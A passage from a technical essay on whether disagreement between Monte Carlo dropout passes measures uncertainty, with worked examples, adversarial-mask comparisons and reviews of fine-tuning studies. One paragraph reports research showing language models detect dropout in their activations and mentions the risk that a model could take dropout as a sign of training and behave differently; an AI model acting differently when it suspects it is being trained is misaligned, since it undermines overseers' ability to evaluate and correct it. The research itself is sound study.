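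"Concrete Dropout" tests its method for learning dropout rates on points scattered around a straight line, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the data increased from 10 points to 10,000, the spread between passes fell, and the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. These rates are still high, given that 10,000 points determine a straight line almost exactly. The width of the layers is probably one reason. With 1,024 units per layer and 10,000 data points, the part of the regularisation term that favours a rate of 0.5 still has a weight of about 0.1. The learned rate therefore depends on the size of the network as well as on the evidence.

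In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal proved for linear models that the best dropout rate goes to zero as the data grow without limit, and so does the spread. Results for deeper networks were mixed. With one setting for the assumed noise in the data, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the training objective than no dropout, even though the network without dropout predicted new data better. One of his suggested explanations is that the rate is part of the model's assumptions, in which case this objective is unsuitable for choosing it. Osband and colleagues add that nothing guarantees how quickly concrete dropout approaches the exact Bayesian answer. Learning the rate thus answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't help to interpret disagreement in a network whose rate was fixed.

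### Sub-models that are too alike

Osband's objection implies that dropout passes can disagree too much when data are plentiful. In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues argue that the passes often disagree too little. They compare dropout with a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The networks in an ensemble share no weights, so they can settle on different solutions where the data permit several. The sub-models of a dropout network share all their weights, and training draws new masks at every step, so each unit has to work alongside any combination of the others. Durasov and colleagues argue that this makes the sub-models' predictions uniform, and that the variance between passes then understates the uncertainty.

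Overlap between masks adds to the problem. At a dropout rate *p*, two masks share on average about (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*) of the units that at least one of them keeps. This fraction is a third at a rate of 0.5 but 82% at the common rate of 0.1, so two passes at 0.1 come from nearly the same network.

Masksembles, the alternative from Durasov and colleagues, trains and runs the network with only a small fixed set of masks and controls how much they overlap. Complete overlap gives a single network, no overlap gives something that behaves like an ensemble, and a very large number of masks reproduces ordinary dropout. On a toy classification problem, less overlap produced more varied predictions away from the training data. The method also reportedly gave better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout on standard image datasets. These results fit their explanation, but Durasov and colleagues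 present the mixing effect itself as a hypothesis. Masksembles also changes both the overlap and the number of masks, so its success doesn't show which matters more.

The two criticisms are compatible. Joint training pulls the sub-models towards the same answer, which would reduce disagreement even on inputs where the data don't determine the answer. A fixed dropout rate keeps some noise in every pass, so some disagreement would remain even on inputs where the data are sufficient. Disagreement would therefore vary too little between inputs.

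### A comparison with Bayesian models

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found this kind of evenness in a direct test. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve with one input and one output, leaving out the middle of the range, and fitted three models. The first was a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The second was a Bayesian neural network, whose weights they drew from the posterior with a slow but more accurate sampling method. The third was a Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution directly on possible curves. According to Gal and Ghahramani's theory, dropout approximates this kind of model.

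A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be narrow near the data and wide in the gap within the data and beyond its ends. In tests by Djupskås and colleagues, the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network behaved this way, but the dropout network's uncertainty band had nearly the same width everywhere and was sometimes narrower away from the data than near it. Increasing the noise widened the band but left it flat. On another problem, with two inputs and a hole in the middle of the data, the dropout network made large errors in the hole, yet its variance there was the same as elsewhere.

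Repeating the experiment with different random starting points gave different curves but similarly flat bands. Pooling the passes of several separately trained networks widened the band in the gap and at the ends, and training those networks without dropout brought it closer still to the Bayesian models. The useful information about missing data came from differences between networks, as Durasov and colleagues would predict.

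This is strong evidence that dropout disagreement can fail to reveal a gap in the data, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. The networks were very small, the dropout rate was fixed, and the task was to predict a number, not a class. In *Deep Insights*, Gal reports that larger networks seem to give better uncertainty estimates, with more spread far from the data, and his carbon dioxide networks had 1,024 units per layer. He also points out that the usual Gaussian process becomes uncertain away from the data because of the prior the user chooses. The Gaussian process is therefore not a neutral standard, although the errors in the gap show that wider bands would have been right in this case. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method completely would require further experiments.

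### Models trained without dropout

These arguments all concern networks trained with dropout. Many large language models used no dropout during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from a huge body of text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline in dropout rates from the original 0.5. Well-known language models of 2018 to 2020, such as BERT and GPT-2, used 0.1, and the developers of the later LLaMA models report no dropout. A model trained on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, so it has little need for dropout to prevent overfitting.

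Liu and colleagues pretrained language models with up to 1.4 billion weights at different dropout rates. Models without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Switching dropout off after the first 35% of training was still worse than never using it. Some developers still use dropout in large models, so an engineer has to check each case.

If a model has never had dropout, its training did not fit any distribution *q*, and a dropout mask at prediction time is not a sample from anything the model learned. The passes may disagree simply because training never prepared the weights for missing units. Fine-tuning often switches dropout on, however. Liu and colleagues used a rate of 0.15 for one task, even in models pretrained without dropout. The masks then affect only a short last stage of training, and the Bayesian derivation doesn't cover this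 mixture of training with and without dropout.

Language models can recognise when dropout is applied to them. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights, none of which was trained with dropout according to its documentation. They put two sentences in a prompt, applied dropout inside the network while it processed one of them, and asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. At high enough rates, every model chose correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The models also answered an easy question about the content of the sentences correctly over a wide range of rates, so they were not just choosing the altered sentence whatever the question. In one model whose intermediate versions are public, the ability was already present after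 pretraining.

Perturbations were harder to recognize in a single sentence with no other to compare it with. No model labeled more than 12.6% of unaltered sentences as perturbed. At the highest rates that did not harm performance on the easy questions, most models labeled at least 66% of altered sentences as perturbed.

These results matter for Monte Carlo dropout because it assumes that a masked pass is one more sample of the model's ordinary behaviour. If the mask leaves a trace that can influence the answer, part of the disagreement may be a reaction to the mask itself. Fornasiere and colleagues did not test whether this happens when the model isn't asked about perturbations, but they discuss a related risk, that a model could use dropout as a clue that it is in training and behave differently. However, a mask doesn't necessarily change the answer. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, answered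 at least 95% of the easy questions correctly at dropout rates up to 0.46.

### Sensitivity to internal noise

Even without a prior or posterior, disagreement still measures instability under internal noise, and this weaker reading applies to any network, however it was trained. Suppose that dropout acts on one layer and that *s* is a score the network computes from it, such as the score for "dog". If the masks change the score only moderately, its variance between passes is approximately

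$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \left(y_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial y_i}\right)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the normal output of unit *i* and the derivative measures how strongly the score responds to that unit. Each term in brackets is roughly the unit's contribution to the score.

The variance is larger when a few units contribute most of the score than when many units contribute a little each. For a score of 10 and a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation between passes is about 0.33 in a network where 100 units contribute 0.1 each, and about 1.7 in one where four units contribute 2.5 each. Both networks give the same score with dropout off, and they could have learned from the same photographs. The difference in disagreement comes from how each network computes the score, and it doesn't show how much evidence the network had.

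## Random masks compared with adversarial perturbations

The variance between dropout passes depends on the squares of the units' contributions to a score, so a unit counts the same whether it supports the label "dog" or opposes it. Someone who wanted to change the label would switch off only the units that support "dog". A random mask drops both kinds, so it is usually much weaker than a chosen change, even when it affects more of the network.

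Random masks and adversarial perturbations also differ in where they act and how large they are.

| Change | Location | Selection | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout mask | Usually hidden units | Random | Depends on the dropout rate, often a tenth of the units or more |
| Adversarial mask | Usually hidden units | Chosen to change the prediction as much as possible | Limited, for example to a fixed number of units |
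| Random noise on the input | Pixels or other input values | Random | Any size |
| Adversarial perturbation | Pixels or other input values | Chosen to make the model err | Small, often too small to see |

When a random mask and an adversarial mask drop the same number of units in the same layer, comparing them isolates the effect of which units are dropped. Masks can also be applied to pixels. In *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*, Yang and Ji (2019) multiply an image by a pattern of zeros and ones, and search for the pattern that changes the prediction most while keeping as many pixels as possible. The resulting masks block the most informative regions of the image, which randomly scattered zeros would rarely do.

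### A score with 100 contributions

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" if its score is positive and "wolf" if the score is negative. The score is the sum of contributions from 100 units, each either +0.1 or −0.1. For this photograph, 54 contributions are positive and 46 are negative, so the score is 5.4 − 4.6 = 0.8.

At a dropout rate of 0.1, a random mask drops ten units on average. About 5.4 of them are positive and 4.6 negative, so their effects mostly cancel. If a mask drops *A* positive units and *B* negative ones, the score becomes

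$$\tilde{s} = \frac{0.1\,(8 - A + B)}{0.9}.$$

The sign changes only if *A* exceeds *B* by at least nine. This happens in about 0.6% of passes, and the score is exactly zero in another 0.8%. Ten passes would show no change of sign about 95% of the time.

Now suppose someone chooses the mask and drops ten positive units. The remaining contributions add up to 4.4 − 4.6 = −0.2, or −0.22 after the usual division by 0.9, so the label is always "wolf". This mask drops no more units than a random mask does on average, and dropping nine positive units would have been enough. Among random masks that drop exactly ten units, only about 1 in 720 drops ten positive ones. Most random masks that change the sign drop more units, about 13 on average.

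Choosing a harmful mask is easy here because each unit's contribution is its output multiplied by a weight. In a deep network, the effect of dropping one unit depends on which others are missing, so finding a harmful mask takes a search algorithm, such as those some training methods use.

### The square-root gap

The same reasoning applies to any number of units. Suppose that a mask drops *k* units with contributions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each of size *a*, and that positive and negative contributions are about equally common. For a random mask, the average square of the total it removes is

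$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[c_i^2] + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[c_i c_j] \approx k a^2,$$

because the products of different contributions are positive about as often as negative. The typical change is therefore $a\sqrt{k}$. A chosen mask removes contributions of one sign only, so its effect is $ka$, which is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large. (If one sign is slightly more common, random masks also shrink the score by a fraction *p* on average, but the rescaling makes up for this.)

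The gap is only a factor of about 3 with ten dropped units, but it is much larger in a wide network. Suppose a network has 10,000 units, of which 5,100 each add 0.1 to the score and 4,900 each subtract 0.1. The score is 20, and at a dropout rate of 0.1 its standard deviation between passes is about 3.3. A chosen mask can change the sign by dropping only 201 of the units that add to the score, a fifth of the 1,000 units that a random mask drops on average. But zero is six standard deviations from the score, so a random mask changes the sign about once in a billion passes, too rarely for any practical number of passes to reveal this weakness.

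The gap also explains how a network can learn to work with random masks but still be easy to attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier was. Dropout had trained it only on changes that mostly cancel out.

### When a few units matter most

The square-root rule assumes that the contributions have similar sizes, but some large language models depend heavily on very few units. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal would ruin the model. It measured damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. In a model with 72 billion weights, switching off three chosen units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000. Switching off up to 1,000 random units raised it only gradually, both in that model and in two others of similar size.

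This comparison shows how much the units differ in importance, but it doesn't test dropout. Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion units in the 72-billion-weight model, so a random sample of 1,000 is about one in a million and would almost never include any of the critical three. Dropout at a rate of 0.1, applied to the layers containing those three, would drop all of them in about one pass out of 1,000, along with about a tenth of the other units in those layers.

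Qin and colleagues also tested removing every combination of the four critical units in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, which had a perplexity of 17.9 when intact. Removing any one of the four raised this to 18.5 at most, removing any three raised it to between 22 and 25, and removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Unlike in the linear example, where each dropped unit does the same damage, random passes over the language model could therefore drop one or two critical units many times without revealing the collapse. At a dropout rate of 0.1, only one pass in 10,000 would drop all four.

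Models differ widely in how many units must be switched off before they fail. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, examined two models that describe images, each with about 7 billion weights. In one kind of layer, switching off five units was enough to make LLaVA-1.5 produce nothing, whatever the object in the picture. InstructBLIP failed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 units, depending on the object. Some of this difference may come from the search method, because Lu and colleagues ranked the units by a different formula in each model. They also switched units off in ranked order, so they may have missed a smaller harmful set.

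### Random and adversarial noise on the input

A similar square root appears when noise changes the input directly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest distance from an input to the decision boundary, which an ideal attacker would use, with the distance in a random direction. They proved that for an input with *d* values, such as the colour values of an image, the distance in a random direction is typically about $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest one.

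For a linear classifier, the reason is the same cancellation as before. Only the part of a change that lies along the classifier's weights affects the score, and a random direction in *d* dimensions has about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any given line. In one of the image networks Fawzi and colleagues tested, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400.

They also studied a mixture of random and adversarial noise. Chance first selects *m* directions, and an attacker then finds the smallest harmful change that combines them. The necessary size is

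$$\|r_m\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|,$$

where $r^*$ is the smallest harmful change overall. If *m* is 1% of *d*, the attacker needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest one, which may still be invisible in an image. A small amount of choice thus removes most of the protection that randomness gives.

The result holds with high probability over the random directions, so an unlucky direction can still be harmful. It also requires the boundary between each pair of relevant classes to be smooth and almost flat near the input. In the proof for nonlinear classifiers, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5*d*/*m* times the shortest distance from the input to the boundary. For a single random direction (*m* = 1) and $\sqrt{d}$ = 400, this factor is 800,000. The approximation is loose for a single direction and becomes precise only when *m* is in the hundreds.

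Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks with 1,000 images each, with *m* ranging from a hundredth to a quarter of *d*. The measured distances were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. This strongly supports the formula for cases where an attacker has some choice. For purely random noise, they give a single example, a picture of a cauliflower. The noise that made a network label it "artichoke" was clearly visible, while the adversarial change was not. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the theory to other kinds of noise. One is sparse noise, which changes only some of the values and so resembles a dropout mask more closely.

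Dropout masks don't point in uniformly random directions, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but the linear example behaves in much the same way. Suppose that each of the 100 units has an output of 1 and a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. The smallest change that brings the score to zero shifts every output by 0.08 in the harmful direction, and its length (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts) is 0.8. A random change typically has to be $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as long, or about 8, to have the same effect. A random mask at a rate of 0.1 has a length of about 3.3, which is about four times the smallest harmful change but less than half of 8. An attacker limited to masks also needs a larger change than 0.8, because masks can only remove units completely. Dropping nine units with positive weights makes the score negative, but this change has a length of 3 even before the rescaling.

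Fawzi and colleagues' result also gives a reason to use random changes to test for adversarial vulnerability. If the ratio between the two distances is always about $\sqrt{d}$, the inputs that random noise flips most easily are also the closest to the boundary, and so the easiest to attack. The linear example shows the same pattern. With a score of 0.4 instead of 0.8, random masks change the sign in about 9% of passes, and with a score of 1.6, in about one pass in a million.

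However, the flip rate is useful for ranking inputs only near the boundary. In 100 passes, inputs with scores of 1.6 and 3.2 would almost certainly both show no flips, although an attacker could reverse the first with a perturbation half as large. The margin would rank all of these inputs correctly with a single pass and dropout off, so disagreement adds nothing to it in this example. Disagreement could add information in a network where masks disturb some inputs more than others, but only experiments can show whether that information helps predict vulnerability to attack. Detecting an input that an attacker has already altered is a different task, because such an input may lie well beyond the boundary.

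### Dropout as the worst case in a game

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, study generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the inputs. In their game, a statistician chooses the weights to make the average loss small, while an adversary multiplies each input by random noise to make it large. They prove that dropout is the most harmful noise available to the adversary, whatever weights the statistician chooses, so training with dropout is the statistician's best defence.

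The adversary's noise factor for each input must average 1 and stay between 0 and 1/(1 − *p*). It must be independent of the noise on the other inputs and of the data.

The proof relies on the loss being convex, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Let *f*(ξ) be the loss as a function of the noise factor ξ for one input, with everything else fixed. The line between the two extreme values of ξ gives

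$$f(\xi) \le \big(1-(1-p)\xi\big)\,f(0) + (1-p)\,\xi\,f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{1-p}\right).$$

Since ξ has mean 1, the right-hand side has mean $p\,f(0) + (1-p)\,f(1/(1-p))$. This is the average loss when dropout removes the input with probability *p*, so no permitted noise can give a higher average loss. Repeating the step for each input completes the argument.

For linear regression, Blanchet and colleagues work out what dropout does to the average squared error over *n* training examples. It becomes

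$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\Big(y_i - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \beta_j^2 x_{ij}^2\right],$$

where $x_{ij}$ is input *j* of example *i*, $\beta_j$ is its weight and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The added term is the variance between dropout passes for that example. Defending against this adversary therefore means making the passes agree more, as long as the fit to the data doesn't suffer too much. For this model and this adversary, disagreement does measure a kind of vulnerability.

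But the adversary in the game is much weaker than an ordinary attacker. The noise must be independent of the data, so the adversary must choose one distribution of masks for all inputs and can't tailor the mask to a particular photograph. The theorem identifies the distribution with the highest average loss, and most masks drawn from it may do little harm.

The 100-unit example shows how large the difference can be. If the units are inputs to a logistic regression and "dog" is correct, the loss for a score *s* is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. With dropout off, the loss is 0.371. Averaged over random masks at a rate of 0.1, it rises to 0.383, and the theorem guarantees that no other permitted noise can raise this average further. The mask that drops ten chosen positive units raises the loss to 0.810.

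Requiring each input's noise to be independent of the others' also restrains the adversary. Suppose the same 54 inputs support "dog" in every photograph. An adversary who could drop all 54 together, with probability 0.1, would change the sign in 10% of passes instead of 0.6%, without looking at any photograph. The noise on each input alone would still be ordinary dropout noise.

Blanchet and colleagues use the theorem to show that the average loss on new data can't exceed the dropout loss on the training data if the new data differ from the training data only by permitted noise. They point out that real new data will generally not meet this condition. An image that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel, based on its content, does not meet it either.

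The theorem also does not extend to deep networks as a whole. If a network's final layer is a generalised linear model, the loss is convex in the noise on the last hidden layer, so the result holds for masks there. Noise in earlier layers passes through nonlinear functions, so the loss may not be convex in that noise. For example, if a network makes its worst errors when an input has half its normal value, noise that often halves the input could do more harm than noise that either removes it or enlarges it slightly. Blanchet and colleagues found no general answer for noise at a network's inputs. They argue only informally that dropout may be close to the worst case when the noise is small and the network predicts a number.

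An attacker can choose dropout masks maliciously instead of leaving them to chance. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) considers an attacker who decides which units dropout removes during training but must keep the normal dropout rate and rescaling. This attacker can damage the trained model, sometimes without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. Ordinary dropout at the same rate does no such damage, so the harm comes from how the attacker selects the masks.

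### Changes in a hidden layer and changes to the input

A harmful mask in a hidden layer does not necessarily correspond to a harmful change in the photograph, because a mask can produce patterns of unit outputs that an attacker could not produce with any photograph.

Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout as data augmentation*, tried to translate dropout masks into changes to the input. For each image and mask, they searched for a second image that would produce the same unit outputs with dropout off as the first image did under the mask. They first did this in networks with one hidden layer that had learned to reproduce their inputs. The resulting digits and objects were still recognisable but had lost the features that the dropped units respond to. In classifiers with two hidden layers, they found images that approximately reproduced the masks' effects in both layers at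 once. Training on these images without dropout gave about the same accuracy as training with dropout. In small networks, then, a random mask acts somewhat like a change to the input, though not necessarily a small one.

The translation fails in larger networks with masks in several layers, where almost no combination of masks has an exact equivalent among images. Suppose that some image exactly reproduces the masked outputs of the first layer. With dropout off, the second layer then computes its normal outputs from them. These match the masked outputs of the second layer only if the second mask drops none of the active units (those with outputs above zero). For a layer of 1,000 units with 15% of them active and a dropout rate of 0.5, the probability of this is 0.5¹⁵⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁵. (Bouthillier and colleagues give 10⁻⁴⁷, an error that doesn't affect their argument.)

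The reverse problem is more serious for anyone who wants to use disagreement as a test for attacks, because a tiny change to the input can have a large effect in the hidden layer. Take the 100-unit network again and suppose that all its units have an output of 1 for the photograph of the dog. In one version of the network, these outputs are constant. In another version, each of the 54 units that support "dog" computes

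$$y = 1 - 50\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. In this photograph the two pixels are equally bright, so the outputs are again 1. Masks on the hidden layer have exactly the same effects in both versions, and every measure of dropout disagreement gives the same result.

In the second version, however, brightening the first pixel by one of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image lowers each of the 54 outputs to about 0.80. The positive contributions fall from 5.4 to about 4.3, the negative ones stay at 4.6, and the label changes to "wolf". In the first version, changing the two pixels has no effect. Masks on the hidden layer can't distinguish the two networks, because they differ only in how the hidden outputs respond to the pixels.

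## How disagreement changes during fine-tuning

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the classifier on a few thousand photographs of dogs and wolves, then repeats the ten passes over the same photograph of a dog. Fine-tuning changes both the margin and the effect of the masks on it, and the flip rate depends on the ratio between the two. The flip rate may therefore not fall, even though the network has learned more about dogs.

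### Margin and noise

Let *m* be the full model's margin for an input, and suppose that the masks add noise to it with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. If many units contribute to the margin, the noise is roughly normal, and the flip rate is approximately

$$F \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Fine-tuning usually raises *m* on the training examples, since that lowers the loss, but the larger weights that raise *m* can raise *s* too. Rescaling all the scores leaves the flip rate unchanged, so it falls only if *m* grows faster than *s*.

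The values of *m* and *s* in this table are invented for illustration. The last column gives the variance between passes of the predicted class's probability when there are two classes.

| Input | *m* | *s* | Flip rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any input, before fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.0024 |
| Training input, after fine-tuning | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.009 |
| Held-out input, after fine-tuning | 1 | 0.8 | 11% | 0.023 |

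Fine-tuning cuts the flip rate almost to zero on training inputs but only from 16% to 11% on held-out inputs. If the held-out margin had reached only 0.6, the flip rate would have risen to 23%. The variance rises on both, about fourfold on training inputs and ninefold on held-out ones. Before fine-tuning, nearly all passes give the predicted class a probability between 0.45 and 0.65, so a flip changes the probability very little. Afterwards, the held-out input's probability ranges from about 0.35 to 0.93. Two researchers could therefore report opposite trends from the same run if one measured flips and the other measured variance.

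Engineers usually replace a pretrained network's output layer with a new one that has random weights, so the first labels are arbitrary. If flips fall over the first few hundred steps, that may only mean the new layer has started to learn.

### Dropout and adapters

Fine-tuning with dropout penalises variance between passes, as in linear regression, and so gives the network a reason to keep *s* small. For two classes, let *m* be the margin in favour of the correct class and *q* the probability that the full model gives to that class. Expanding the average loss over masks to second order gives

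$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big] \approx \ln(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,q(1-q).$$

The second term carries less weight the better the network already fits the example. Its factor *q*(1 − *q*) falls from about 0.25 at a margin of 0.2 to 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. The pressure to make masks harmless therefore fades as training goes on, and it never applies directly to held-out inputs. Without dropout this term is absent, and *s* can grow freely as long as the full model fits the data. Other things being equal, fine-tuning without dropout should leave more disagreement than fine-tuning with it, but none of the studies below compares the two across checkpoints (versions of a network saved at different points in training).

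How disagreement changes also depends on which weights are trained. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each pretrained weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that a layer computes (*W* + *BA*)*h* from its input *h*. *B* normally starts at zero, so if the dropout masks act only on the input to the adapter (*BA*), every pass gives the same output at the first step, and disagreement can only rise from there. If the masks act on the whole network, disagreement starts at the pretrained model's level and can rise or fall. Some methods, such as R-Drop and, for adapters, CD-LoRA, train the passes to agree, so a fall in disagreement is expected with them.

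### Dropout passes over language models

Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*. To measure disagreement, they ran 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1 and computed the mutual information for each token (a word or part of a word). They fine-tuned three models of roughly one to two billion weights with LoRA, usually for one epoch (one run through the training data). They report that disagreement falls with training, and that the tokens with the most disagreement shift from structural ones, such as the marker that ends a turn in a conversation, to harder content, such as arithmetic.

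The evidence for this shift is an example text with the tokens coloured by disagreement. Liu, Benjamin and Zador do not plot disagreement by training step or report separate averages for training and held-out text. The shift also occurred under their own training method, which computes the loss only on the tokens that the model predicts worst. They credit that method with reducing disagreement, but models trained with it also overfitted. After training on a set of general instructions, they did better on similar questions and worse on a separate test of following instructions. Dropout passes can thus agree more on a network's new task while the network gets worse at other tasks.

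An older study allows a comparison between dropout and the course of training itself. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, and recorded the probability of the correct label for every example after each epoch. They call the mean of these probabilities the confidence and their standard deviation the variability:

$$\hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(q_i^{(e)} - \hat{\mu}_i\right)^2},$$

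where *E* is the number of epochs, $q_i^{(e)}$ is the probability for example *i* after epoch *e*, and $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the mean. The examples fall into three groups. Most have high confidence and low variability, so the network learns them easily. Some have high variability, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call these ambiguous. The rest have low confidence and low variability, which means that the network keeps rejecting the given label.

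Many examples in the last group had wrong labels. A simple classifier that used only the confidence flagged possibly mislabelled examples in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-gap sentences. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample and judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. The most variable third of WinoGrande was useful for training. A network trained on only that third scored 87.6% on a related test from another source, compared with 86.0% for one trained on the full set. The first network scored one point lower on WinoGrande itself.

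In an appendix, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared variability across epochs with the standard deviation between dropout passes on WinoGrande's development set. The correlation was 0.39, so one measure accounts for about 15% of the variance in the other. They give a 95% interval of 0.390 to 0.393, which is far too narrow for 1,268 examples; the usual formula gives about 0.34 to 0.44. The measures may differ partly because the network used for the epoch-by-epoch probabilities had trained on the development set, while the one used for the dropout passes had not.

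The two measures would differ even without this mismatch. If the probability of the correct label over six epochs is 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the variability is 0.31, which is high, yet the dropout passes may all agree after the last epoch. The comparison also used dropout passes from a single trained network, so it doesn't show how dropout disagreement changes from one checkpoint to the next.

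Evidence from image classifiers suggests that instability during fine-tuning depends partly on the input. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) examined which retinal scans and bird photographs classifiers forget as training continues. Two runs of the same type of network with different random seeds agreed on which examples were fragile, with a correlation of 0.37 to 0.59. Agreement between different types of network was lower by 0.145 on the scans and 0.173 on the bird photographs. This evidence is again indirect, because it concerns changes over time and does not involve dropout masks.

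### Noise in the layers of BERT

Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, used Gaussian noise instead of dropout masks. They fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 24 layers, to recognise paraphrases. They then added noise with 5% of the output's magnitude to the output of one layer and measured how far the outputs of the layers above moved. The noise faded quickly in the lower layers, but its effect was volatile in the upper ones. The more accurate fine-tuned models usually had steadier upper layers.

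This comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't establish that a given model becomes less sensitive to noise as it improves. Hua and colleagues also reduced the sensitivity deliberately. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty on the squared change that the noise causes in the outputs of the layers above, so training directly favors a smaller *s*.

The RTE task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with about 2,500 training pairs. Over 25 random seeds, the penalty raised average accuracy on held-out pairs from 70.1% to 73.3% and lowered the standard deviation between runs from 1.84 to 1.55 points. Adding noise without the penalty gave only 70.6%. The gap between training and held-out accuracy fell from 25.8 points to 17.4, mostly because training accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.7%. On this task at least, lower sensitivity to noise came with better generalisation,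 although the penalty may have helped in other ways too.

A longer version of the work, *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), tested question answering on material from other sources. The penalty with plain Gaussian noise raised RoBERTa-large's average scores on six such datasets by 0.2 to 1.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. These gains on shifted inputs are consistent but small. The researchers chose random noise over adversarial noise because they believed real data rarely vary in the most harmful directions, so they were not trying to make the model resist attacks.

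In the same paper, however, a variant with stronger noise sometimes made training on RTE unstable or caused it to collapse. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) similarly argues that noise-based methods in general can increase divergence because nothing in them directly stabilises training. "Stability" here means that repeated runs succeed, and a successful run can still produce a network whose dropout passes disagree.

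### Overfitting and confident errors

An overfitted network can have large margins on inputs it gets wrong. Suppose it mislabels 20 of 100 held-out photographs, each with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2. A random pass flips about three of the wrong labels. If further training raises their values to *m* = 2 and *s* = 0.8, a pass flips about 0.1 labels on average. All 20 errors remain, but disagreement between passes no longer reveals them.

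Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, observed something like this, although they compared separately trained adapters instead of dropout masks. They fine-tuned Mistral-7b, a language model with seven billion weights, five times with LoRA, training about 3.4 million weights in each adapter. The main experiment used 9,741 multiple-choice training questions from CommonsenseQA. The loss on held-out questions was lowest after the third of ten epochs, then rose because the models grew more confident in wrong answers, while accuracy hardly fell.

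Balabanov and Linander also tested these models on questions from other subjects. On social science questions, the entropy of the mean prediction fell as the models overfitted, and they concluded that the models were finding features that gave confident but wrong answers. Low entropy also limits disagreement, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the mean prediction. If the mean prediction is almost certain and wrong, nearly all the models must be giving the same wrong answer.

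On science and engineering questions, by contrast, mutual information rose more on wrong answers than on right ones between epoch 3 and epoch 6, so disagreement became a better sign of a wrong answer as overfitting set in. On CommonsenseQA itself, the five models' averaged prediction had a much lower loss in the later epochs than a typical single model's, which indicates that the models were making confident but different predictions. There was no significant gap with the two smaller training sets, which had about 400 questions each.

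Overfitting can therefore raise or lower disagreement between separately trained models, depending on whether they learn the same mistakes. Dropout passes may behave differently. As Durasov and colleagues stressed, the sub-models share their weights, so they could all repeat an error on which five separate adapters would have disagreed.

### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

Random masks can also be part of the fine-tuning data. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, did this in order to test explanation methods, which pick out the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction. A common test removes those parts and checks whether the prediction changes. But an image with black patches looks like nothing in the training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. Zheng and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs from which they have randomly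 removed up to a fraction β of the elements:

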